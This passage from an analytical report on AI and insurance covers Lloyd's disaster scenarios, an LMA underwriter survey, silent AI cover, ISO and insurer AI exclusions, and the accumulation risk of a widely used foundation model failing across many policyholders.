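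Lloyd's recommends the scenarios for contingency planning and for exercises in which senior staff act out a crisis. It says they are useful for thinking creatively about plausible futures rather than for making accurate predictions. They can also show which countries would lose the most under the model's assumptions. The payments attack would cost the United States $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. An underwriter could not set a premium from these numbers, because they don't depend on what any policy covers.

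### Pandemics and solar storms

Lloyd's (2024) applied the same method to a human pandemic, and Lloyd's (2025) to a solar storm. Dividing the expected loss by the average loss gives the combined probability that the modellers must have used.

| Scenario | Average loss if it happens | Range across severities | Expected loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments attack | $3.5 trillion | $2.2–16 trillion | $140 billion | about 4% |
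| Human pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $7.3–41.7 trillion | $396 billion | about 2.9% |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $1.2–9.1 trillion | $17 billion | about 0.7% |

The payments attack is a little worse than the solar storm by the headline figures, but about eight times worse by expected loss, because Lloyd's considers it much more likely. Lloyd's also considers it more likely than a pandemic.

Readers would be right to hesitate before relying on that ranking, because the probabilities have very different support.

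The modellers had records of solar flares since 1976 and academic studies of extreme storms for the solar storm scenario, and past outbreaks and Covid-19 data for the pandemic. Lloyd's cites only "several risk factors" for the payments attack, and no cyber attack has yet done damage on this scale, so the 3.32% can't be checked against past events.

### What an AI scenario would need

None of the scenarios appears to be about AI. Besides the three in the table, the topics Lloyd's names are geopolitical conflict, economic stagnation, and extreme weather that leads to food and water shortages. Lloyd's spoke of nine scenarios in 2023 but called the March 2025 solar storm study the seventh and final one. It has written separately about generative AI and cyber attacks.

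An AI scenario would need a specific event. For example, a foundation model (a large AI model on which many companies build products) might go offline for two weeks, or give slightly wrong answers for six months before anyone noticed. The outage would suit the Lloyd's method quite well, because work would stop on a known date and later resume.

The model is poorly suited to estimating losses from an AI's wrong answers. If accountants relied on those answers and clients sued, the damages would move money from insurers to clients and barely change GDP. The model could therefore show a small economic loss from a failure that cost liability insurers billions. That is a serious drawback if AI mainly affects liability insurance, as Swiss Re thought in 2025.

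The modellers would also have to know who was exposed. In the solar storm study, a city's magnetic latitude roughly indicates its exposure, because places nearer the magnetic poles are at greater risk. For AI, the modellers would need to know which companies use which models, what they use them for, and how fast they could switch to another supplier or go back to doing the work by hand.

The estimated loss would also depend on the baseline GDP forecast. If that forecast already assumes that AI will make companies more productive, losing the technology will look more expensive than if it doesn't. The probabilities would rest on judgement, as they do for the payments attack. Before an insurer could use the result, someone would have to work out which policies would pay and up to what limits.

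### The scenarios syndicates have to run

Realistic Disaster Scenarios do account for policies and limits. Lloyd's specifies a disaster, each syndicate estimates its own losses, and Lloyd's adds them up to estimate the whole market's loss. This measures accumulation directly, but it doesn't estimate how likely the disaster is.

The Lloyd's page *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists the compulsory events, which are mostly windstorms and earthquakes, plus a British flood, terrorism and cyber risks. Each syndicate must also devise two events of its own that could cause it material losses the other scenarios don't capture. Syndicates must report more specialised scenarios, including aviation collisions and liability risks, only when the loss exceeds a certain size. AI isn't on the list, but a syndicate could choose an AI failure as one of its own two events.

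Under *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, a set of Lloyd's instructions, a syndicate's estimated loss from a scenario before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of the sum of its required capital and forecast profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30%. If capital and profit total £100 million, an estimated loss of £80 million is within the limits only if reinsurers would bear at least £50 million of it.

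Lloyd's is now replacing the cyber scenarios. In late 2025 it began work on four new ones with the LMA and outside suppliers, partly because of feedback about the existing set's relevance. Syndicates had to report against both the old and new scenarios in 2026 so that Lloyd's could compare the losses. If AI enters the compulsory exercises soon, it will probably be through these cyber scenarios. That would leave out much of the liability risk, such as bad professional advice, which can cause losses without a hack or a computer outage.

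### What underwriters told the LMA

In January 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) published a report on AI loss scenarios, its first on the subject according to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*. The LMA had no underwriting or claims data on AI, so it surveyed its members for their opinions. It drew up 65 scenarios across ten classes of insurance and invited members to answer 31 questions on any they knew about. It collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios received enough answers to report.

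| Scenario | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity: AI gives clients wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| Cyber: an AI malfunction stops a system and interrupts business | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Accident and health: a self-driving car's error injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Product recall: goods that AI designed or made cause harm | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

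The viability score reflects whether respondents thought clients were already using AI in the way described, how widely, and whether the AI was making real decisions. The magnitude score is the share of a typical policy limit that a loss might use up. The LMA multiplied the two scores to get overall impact. Neither score is a frequency or a sum of money.

Professional indemnity ranked first mainly because of the size of the potential losses. The LMA's examples included wrong tax advice, legal advice that cites invented cases, and faulty architectural drawings. Of those who answered, 58% thought such a loss could reach the full policy limit, compared with 33% across all scenarios.

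The lead over cyber is not robust, however. The LMA says each reported scenario had between six and 19 responses, and the published percentages fit 19 for professional indemnity and probably eight for cyber. If one of those eight respondents had answered "full limit" instead of "up to 15% of the limit", cyber would have come first with a score of about 11.1.

Averages also hide disagreement among respondents. On the self-driving car, 36% expected a loss of no more than 15% of the limit and another 36% thought it could reach the full limit. The average was "medium", an answer that only 18% gave. The LMA also rounded scores inconsistently when it turned them into verbal labels. It rounded viability to the nearest whole number, so 2.82 became "plausible". But it rounded magnitude down, so 3.8 became "medium" instead of "sizeable", which makes the possible losses sound smaller than the answers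 suggested.

Underwriters know what their policies cover and how expensive a professional's mistake can be, so their views on magnitude deserve some weight. They know much less about how clients use AI. Many told the LMA that the questions were hard to answer because insurers collect little information on this. On professional indemnity, a third didn't know whether clients tested their AI adequately, yet 89% rated clients' risk management as adequate. At least a fifth must have given both answers, which suggests that the high rating reflects general trust in accountants and lawyers more than knowledge of their software.

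The main limitation for assessing accumulation is that the LMA asked about one loss at a time. In its report, the LMA compares reliance on AI with reliance on junior staff and remarks that the difference might be a matter of scale, but its scoring does not account for scale. An error at one law firm gets the same score as an identical error at 500 firms, although only the second should worry a reinsurer.

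### Lloyd's on AI in 2026

The survey found only moderate concern among underwriters, but according to the LMA's report, many managing agents' boards had recently ranked AI second only to geopolitical risk. These findings are compatible because a board has to worry about its own company's use of AI as well as its customers'. Firms' own use of AI is spreading quickly. In *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months*, a separate LMA survey with 39 responses, 93% of firms had formal rules for AI or were developing them.

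Lloyd's warned in its market message for the second quarter of 2026 that AI was making cyber risk more uncertain, according to *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026). Rachel Turk, its chief of performance and strategy, attributed this to attackers' use of AI and to new questions about what policies cover. She added that without a history of cyber catastrophes, insurers' assumptions about them were "widely open to interpretation". Lloyd's did not estimate AI losses in the message, but it said cyber prices were barely adequate and weakening fast, which leaves insurers less room for error if AI makes attacks worse.

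The Lloyd's Market Association's *Finance, Actuarial and Exposure Management Update, Q3 2026* (2026) reports that its exposure management group had finished gathering research on data centre exposures and was due to review it in October. Data centres are one of the easier parts of the problem because insurers can map their locations.

The association's view of policy wording had also changed. *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025) treated AI as a kind of software and asked whether policies needed to distinguish it from other cyber risks. Eighteen months later, the association had written a model definition of AI systems for use in both cover and exclusions, and was about to start work on AI clauses for professional indemnity, which had come first in its survey.

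## Do existing policies already cover AI losses that nobody priced?

Insurers worry about unpriced AI losses largely because they have already paid for unpriced cyber losses. Until the late 2010s, most property and liability policies did not mention hacking. Large companies often bought "all risks" property policies, which pay for damage from any cause they don't exclude, so these policies covered damage from hacking unless they excluded it. General liability policies covered the "publication" of private information under "personal and advertising injury", a heading that also includes defamation. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that policies of this kind required an insurer to defend Portal Healthcare, a records company that had left hospital patients' files where anyone could find them online. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* says that ten years ago, the victim of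 a cyber attack was most likely to find cover in its general liability policy.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The drug maker Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its all-risks property policies, which extended to damaged data and software. Several of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a state. The American and British governments had blamed the attack on Russia's military. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The exclusion was written with armies in mind, and both courts declined to extend it to the malware. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

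In 2019, Lloyd's told its syndicates that every policy had to state whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. Property damage policies had to comply from January 2020, and liability and reinsurance contracts followed in stages. Syndicates could comply by excluding cyber losses, so the change often reduced cover, and clients who wanted it back had to buy a separate cyber policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similar change is now happening with AI, as some insurers offer explicit cover and others exclude it.

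### How far the comparison with cyber holds

In 2024, Swiss Re warned about "silent AI", meaning AI-caused losses that a policy neither names nor excludes, and so may cover without having been priced for them. It is harder to establish that a policy covers such losses without having been priced for them than that it neither names nor excludes them.

The insurer Chubb thinks most AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or discrimination, and its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* calls AI "a multiplier of existing insured perils". If that is right, existing premiums already allow for part of the loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 accountancy firms, 2% of them face a claim each year, and the average claim costs $200,000. The insurer needs $4 million a year to pay claims, or $4,000 per firm. If the firms start using AI and it makes as many mistakes as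 their junior staff did, $4,000 is still the right price, even if the insurer never considered AI.

If AI pushes the claim rate up to 3%, the insurer is $2,000 short on every firm, but it will see the increase in its claims record within a few years and can raise its premiums. A change in timing is more dangerous. If AI leaves the average unchanged but makes errors happen together, the insurer might pay nothing for nine years and then face claims against 200 firms in the tenth. The average cost is still $4 million a year, but the insurer has to find $40 million at once, with no warning in its claims record. Chubb's view that AI multiplies familiar risks is therefore less comforting than it first sounds, since its *Risk Management* page lists speed, scale and dependency among the ways AI makes losses more severe and more correlated.

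NotPetya was a new cause of loss for insurers that had priced property policies for fires and storms, whereas AI is more often a new way for people to make familiar mistakes. According to Leung and colleagues, the question with silent cyber is whether a cyber event lies inside some other loss, but with AI the parties may have to argue about whether it was the cause, the tool, the product that failed or just part of the background.

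A cyber attack also usually leaves evidence. But if an architect's drawing is wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether the error came from an AI draft or from the architect who revised it. An AI exclusion is therefore harder to apply than a cyber exclusion, and it may remove more cover, because companies use AI in work they would once have done by hand.

### A loss for each line

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Google's AI search summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company, which says it lost $25 million of sales in 2024 as customers cancelled. Defamation of this kind falls under general liability insurance, but the standard American policy excludes defamation claims against internet search companies, so Google's case is a poor test of coverage. If a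 furniture shop's chatbot invented a lawsuit against a competitor, the shop would have a good case for making its insurer defend it, unless its policy had an AI exclusion.

The obvious example in product liability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in 2024 over her son's suicide. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* describes it as the first case to allege bodily injury from a conversation with an AI chatbot. The company argued that product liability law didn't apply because its chatbot was a service. The court disagreed and let the case proceed. The case is closer to the NotPetya pattern than most AI losses are, because an insurer pricing cover for a software company would not traditionally have expected a claim over a death.

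Professional indemnity shows the opposite. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the court fined them and their firm $5,000. If the invented citations had lost a client a winnable case, the client would sue for negligence, and lawyers who fail to check their citations are negligent whatever software they use. Leung and colleagues say that cover would still depend on the policy's wording, but an ordinary policy with no AI exclusion would probably pay.

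Technology companies buy a version of professional indemnity insurance written for bugs, outages and missed service levels. An AI model can give a wrong answer while working as designed, which fits those categories less well.

Directors' and officers' insurers face "AI washing" cases, such as *D'Agostino v. Innodata*, in which shareholders say that managers exaggerated what their company's AI could do. The AI need not have malfunctioned, because the complaint is about what the managers told investors. These policies have always excluded deliberate fraud, so AI changes little except what the statements are about.

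Employment practices liability insurance pays when staff or job applicants allege discrimination or other mistreatment. *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over software that screens applicants, makes such an allegation. Workday supplied the software, so it would probably claim on its technology policy, while an employer sued for using the software would claim on its employment policy. Carrier Management reported that many employment policies refer to "insured persons" or "natural persons", which might let an insurer argue that a model's decision is not covered. The employer could reply that a person decided to use the model.

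Crime insurance pays for theft and fraud, but policies differ on whether they cover money that staff willingly send after being deceived. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when criminals impersonated senior colleagues on a video call and staff in Hong Kong transferred the money. The insurer Coalition sells an add-on for deepfakes, but Leung and colleagues note that such cover may pay for the response to the fraud, while cover for the stolen money still depends on the crime policy.

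According to Chubb, a cyber insurer still treats a chatbot's leak of customers' personal data as a privacy incident. AI agents raise harder questions, but those belong in a discussion of how cyber losses accumulate.

A property insurer might face a claim if an AI controller overheated a furnace and burned down a factory. Property policies are probably less likely than many others to leave AI losses unaddressed, because the Lloyd's rules of 2020 forced many insurers to decide how to treat computer errors, and an AI error is usually a computer error. Liability insurers had less reason to think about mistakes that involve no attack or outage.

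Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) concludes that traditional policies still cover many AI losses. Jones Day is a law firm writing for policyholders, who benefit from that reading, but insurers' behaviour also supports it. Insurers would have less reason to write AI exclusions if they were confident that their policies didn't cover AI losses.

### A chatbot that promises too much

In February 2026 Lockton Re (2026), the reinsurance arm of a large insurance broker, published *Ready or Not* with Armilla, the start-up whose AI warranty Swiss Re had helped to launch. *Ready or Not* reviews the main commercial lines and argues that the losses policies pay for are diverging from the ones insurers meant to cover. According to Carrier Management, it also argues that general liability insurers don't currently model, underwrite or price AI risks.

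The report works through a claim in which a customer-service chatbot makes incorrect warranty commitments, although nobody has hacked it or acted maliciously. Lockton Re says such a loss can fall outside the usual triggers of cyber and liability policies.

Suppose, for example, that a company sells fridges with a two-year warranty, but for several months its chatbot tells customers that the warranty lasts five years. Twenty thousand customers rely on the promise, a tenth of their fridges break down in the third, fourth or fifth year, and each repair costs $300. Keeping the promise would cost the company $600,000, before any legal fees or penalties.

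The company's cyber policy probably won't pay, because cyber cover usually requires a breach, an attack or an outage, and the chatbot was running normally. General liability covers injury, property damage, defamation and a few similar wrongs, none of which the customers have suffered. Product liability probably won't pay either, because the fridges haven't hurt anyone and these policies normally leave the manufacturer to pay for repairs to its own products.

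Professional indemnity comes closest, since it pays for wrong statements. But it normally covers services a business performs for clients, and a fridge maker may not have such a policy. Many policies also exclude obligations the policyholder has taken on by contract. Some insurers have added AI clauses to their technology policies, but Carrier Management reported that these are meant for developers of AI products rather than companies that use them. The fridge maker could sue the chatbot's supplier, which may well have technology cover, though supply contracts often cap what the supplier owes. Directors' and officers' insurance would matter only if shareholders or a regulator pursued the managers.

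So the company would probably pay most of the $600,000 itself, unless it had bought affirmative AI cover of the sort Armilla sells. That makes the scenario an odd illustration of silent AI, because the insurers haven't accidentally covered anything.

The gap would exist without AI, too. If a badly trained call-centre worker had promised one customer a five-year warranty, the company would have been just as uninsured, but it would have paid $300 and barely noticed. The chatbot repeats the mistake 20,000 times, which turns a small business expense into a loss the company might want to insure. Lockton Re and Armilla have a commercial interest in pointing this out, but they are right about scale.

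### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, first dated May 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out which AI losses insurers cover. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain, with 26 insurance items. The threats include hallucination (a model inventing false information), deepfake fraud, and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world comes to differ from its training data. The insurance items are 14 products or add-ons that offer AI cover, six older lines that may cover AI losses silently, and six exclusions or expected exclusions.

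That gives 1,430 combinations. Three people independently sorted each into one of four categories, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. "Affirmative" meant that public material named the threat or used terms broad enough to include it. "Silent" meant that the product neither clearly covered the threat nor excluded it, and "excluded" meant that the product expressly ruled out cover for it. The fourth category was for combinations with no public position. Where the three coders still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious category.

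| Position | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The researchers describe their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound and warn against reading it as evidence that insurers now cover more than half of AI risk. They relied on product pages, press releases, regulatory filings and trade journalism because the contracts insurers sign are seldom public. If a product page said "covers hallucination", they coded it as affirmative, although the contract might contain conditions that defeat most claims.

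Their count of exclusions is probably too low, for a similar reason. They coded the standard American exclusions, which remove cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, as applying to only three of the 55 threats, because the public wording directly captured just those three. They acknowledge that a court could read the same words much more widely. One exclusion by the insurer WR Berkley accounts for 39 of the 91 excluded combinations.

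The percentages also depend heavily on which products are in the table. Fourteen of the 26 columns (54%) are AI products, which helps explain why about half the positions are affirmative. Every column counts equally, so a start-up that has sold AI cover for a year has the same weight as the entire cyber insurance market. The six older lines don't include property insurance, the professional indemnity policies that lawyers and accountants buy, or ordinary general liability, which appears only through the exclusions that insurers may attach to it. The true extent of silent AI could therefore be much larger than 27.5%.

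Several insurance products claim to cover hallucination and copyright infringement, but none claims to cover "shadow AI", staff using AI tools without permission. The researchers also found no public product that covers the failure of one foundation model across many insurers' clients at once.

A companion study compared the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents and found little relation between the two. Seven products were described as covering model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The incident data may explain part of the mismatch because, like the counts Swiss Re used, they omit failures that companies keep quiet.

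### What the American exclusions remove

Most American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional AI exclusions for use from January 2026. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for independent insurance agents, describes the three main forms.

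| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

An insurer that chose CG 40 48 would stop paying for defamation by the furniture shop's chatbot but would still pay if AI-written assembly instructions caused a bookcase to fall on someone. With CG 40 47, it would pay for neither. "Completed operations" means a business's finished work, such as a roof that leaks after the builder has left, so CG 35 08 matters to builders as well as manufacturers. None of the forms would affect the fridge company's warranty claim, because general liability doesn't cover that loss even without them.

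Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and able "to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. A chatbot with scripted answers falls outside that definition. A model that only produces a credit score probably does too, although a score could arguably count as a "response". The wording does not limit the exclusion to AI that the policyholder uses, so an insurer might invoke it when a supplier's AI was at fault.

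Policyholders worry more about the breadth of "arising out of" than about the definition. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises companies to check the words that link the AI to the claim, since some insurers' exclusions apply only to claims "for" particular things.

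WR Berkley went much further in 2025 with what it called an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, professional indemnity and fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans. The exclusion, printed in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It also removes claims over failing to notice somebody else's AI-generated content, statements about AI to investors, and promises by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". The clause on chatbot promises appears to address the warranty problem that Lockton Re later wrote about.

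Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that would include a spam filter. The Insurer (2025) found that Cincinnati Financial started with a definition meant to include all AI, then added a phrase that seemed to narrow it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual defined AI circularly, as anything that uses artificial intelligence. Exclusions worded like this won't give insurers much of the certainty they want, because courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the company that wrote them.

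### How many insurers use the exclusions

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would probably become more common. But AIG told the newspaper that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

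AIG's position is less contradictory than it looks. American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with each state before they can use it, and approval can take months. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might attach only to its riskiest clients' policies or never use.

Rosanes reported that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found no filings of generative AI exclusions in state records in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. The total counts each state separately, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states adds 40 to it. "In force" presumably means that the insurer may use the form, and the data don't show how many policies contain it.

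Seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI exclusion filings in early 2026, and Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28%, according to Big "I"'s account of an analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. About 40% of all the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which start paying once a claim has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. Insurers that sell this cover lose money mainly on very large claims, so their haste to exclude AI suggests that they fear the size of AI losses more than the number. Regulators had approved over 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%. Their objections were usually to overly broad wording, poor definitions or a conflict with state AI laws.

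There is less evidence that insurers are using the forms. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, says CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. But Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The most confident forecast had come from George Lewin-Smith, who expected 95% of insurers to use them immediately. He co-founded the AI insurer Testudo, which sells cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI.

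Counting exclusions may also understate how much insurers are narrowing AI cover. The law firm Fenwick says they are doing so less visibly, through revised definitions, new questions on application forms and extra conditions at renewal. A client could lose cover this way without seeing an exclusion in the policy.

### What the courts have decided

No court seems to have ruled on the scope of any of these AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there had not yet been a test case. She expects the first disputes to involve professional indemnity and directors' and officers' policies.

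The closest ruling to an AI case is about social media. In February 2026 a Delaware court decided that Meta's liability insurers didn't have to pay for its defence against thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm children. General liability insurance covers accidents, and the judge held that the lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct, because they claimed Meta deliberately designed its platforms to hold users' attention (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases*, 2026).

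A company that builds a companion chatbot to be as engaging as possible could face the same objection from its insurer, even if its policy has no AI exclusion. It might then claim on its technology policy, but Mondaq's *Insurance Coverage For Emerging AI And Social Media Liabilities* notes that such policies often exclude bodily injury and define it to include mental anguish. Neither policy might then cover the company. The Delaware ruling is open to appeal and is one court's reading of Californian law. It would also help an insurer much less against a claim over a hallucination, because nobody designs a chatbot to give false information.

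Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists several other basic questions that remain open, including whether suicide breaks the chain of causation between a chatbot and a death, and whether the law should treat an AI system as a product, a professional service or a source of information. An insurer's liability could depend on the answers even where its policy wording is clear.

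### Clarity for insurers, gaps for policyholders

Insurers argue that they need exclusions to be able to sell insurance at all. Lam told Insurance Journal that underwriters who can't exclude a risk they haven't charged for "might just walk away". The argument has some merit, because a builder who loses cover for AI errors is still better off than one who can't buy liability insurance. Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, said in October 2026 that insurers could handle AI liability as they had handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*).

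In the same month, however, John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers would do better to reward clients who manage their AI well. That would require insurers to tell good AI management from bad, which many Lloyd's underwriters surveyed by the LMA found difficult.

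The comparison with cyber is least reassuring on replacement cover. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies. Trades Coverage found no equivalent "admitted" product for contractors who lose AI cover. Admitted products come from state-licensed insurers, and the state regulates their wording. Specialist AI cover exists, but several products are sold outside that system, where policyholders have less protection if the insurer fails.

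Lawyers for policyholders think the exclusions may be weaker than they look. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* sets out their main arguments. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and if any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend all of it. If a client sues an engineer over both an AI-generated calculation and a missed site inspection, the insurer could therefore have to pay for the whole defence. This argument seems strong, since few lawsuits will be purely about AI.

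They also argue that an exclusion can't be so broad that it removes the cover the client paid for. This argument would help a software company whose every product contains AI, but it would do little for a plumber who uses a chatbot to write quotations, because a burst pipe usually has nothing to do with the chatbot. The argument should get stronger as AI spreads through ordinary work, since an exclusion that removed a small part of a policy's cover in 2026 might remove most of it a few years later.

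Their last argument is that if insurers needed to add an AI exclusion in 2026, policies from 2023 without one presumably covered AI losses. Insurers can answer that they were only clarifying what the policies had always meant, but that answer is awkward because the industry has spent several years publishing warnings about silent AI. General liability policies also usually cover injuries that happened during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later. If a chatbot's bad advice injured someone in 2024 and the victim sues in 2027, the claim falls under the 2024 policy, and exclusions added since then don't apply.

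## How could one AI failure lead to thousands of claims?

An insurer can adjust its prices if the AI losses hidden in older policies arrive a few at a time. The greater danger is a single cause that produces claims from thousands of policyholders in the same year. Selling more policies doesn't reduce this danger, for reasons that simple algebra can show.

### What correlation does to a pool of policies

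Suppose an insurer covers n equal risks. Each has a variance of s², which measures how far the loss tends to stray from its expected value. Each pair has a correlation of r, which is 0 if the two losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the insurer's total loss is the sum of the n separate variances, plus r·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of matching one risk with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

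s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

Adding policies shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but does not change the final r, so the variance never falls below r·s². Even a weak correlation matters in a large pool. With 10,000 policies and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average loss (the square root of its variance) is about ten times what it would be if losses were independent.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, its 1-in-200-year loss is about $126 million.

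Now suppose each firm's chance of an unrelated claim is only 0.6%, but a fault in a shared AI model also has a 1% chance each year of hitting 4,000 of the firms. The unrelated claims cost $60 million a year on average, and the fault adds 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is about $4.1 billion. The last column of the table shows a third insurer, whose policyholders share a fault that is rarer but hits more of them.

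| | No shared fault | 1-in-100-year fault hits 4,000 firms | 1-in-400-year fault hits 8,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unrelated claim, per firm | 1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss in a typical year | $100 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Correlation between two firms' claims | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $126 million | $4.1 billion | $106 million |
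| Loss in a year with the fault | – | $4.1 billion | $8.1 billion |

In 99 years out of 100, the second insurer pays about $60 million and looks more profitable than the first. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without the fault, and it might then conclude from its own records that it could cut its premiums by 40%.

The third insurer is in a worse position, but standard measures don't show it. Its claims are as correlated as the second insurer's, yet its 1-in-200-year loss is lower than it would be with no shared fault, because the fault happens less often than once in 200 years. If the insurer held only the capital that the European rule requires, an $8.1 billion loss would ruin it.

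Investors also expect a return on the capital an insurer holds. To survive its 1-in-200-year loss, the second insurer needs almost $4 billion more than its expected claims. If investors want 8% a year on that, the capital costs about $32,000 per firm, on top of $10,000 for expected claims. For the first insurer, the extra cost is about $200 per firm. Leung and colleagues make roughly this point when they argue that no client would pay a premium high enough to cover the failure of a foundation model. A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes would need less extra capital, but its price would still be well above $10,000.

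### A fault in a widely used model

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (March 2026) that because so much AI relies on a few foundation model providers, a critical flaw in one model "could trigger claims across thousands of unrelated policyholders simultaneously" (quoted in The Royal Gazette, *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*). Gallagher Re advised reinsurers to model these correlations and to limit what they would pay for accumulated AI losses.

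Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once. Tom's Hardware reported his comments in *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

An insurer can lose $500 million through one large client, or through a thousand clients that each lose $500,000 when a shared AI model fails. With one large client, the insurer knows the most it can lose, because the policy states a limit, and it can share that amount among reinsurers in advance. With a shared model, the most it can lose is the sum of the limits on every policy whose holder relies on the model, and insurers rarely know which policies those are. Reinsurers would also receive claims from many insurers at the same time.

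Leung and colleagues give three examples of possible failures: an update that makes a model hallucinate on certain kinds of question, a security hole in the systems that run it, and a regulator's decision to take it off the market. They point out that model failures have no obvious scale of severity, such as wind speed for hurricanes. Policy limits cap the possible loss, so it is not unbounded, as they claim, but the cap may be far more than the insurer has. In the example above, the cap would be $10 billion if each firm had a $1 million limit for the year.

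Whether one fault could realistically reach 4,000 firms out of 10,000 depends partly on how many of them rely on the same AI provider. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a review of business spending on AI, put Anthropic's share of what companies pay to build models into their own software at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models (The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*). The two firms used different samples at different times, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and each found that the company it had invested in had the largest share.

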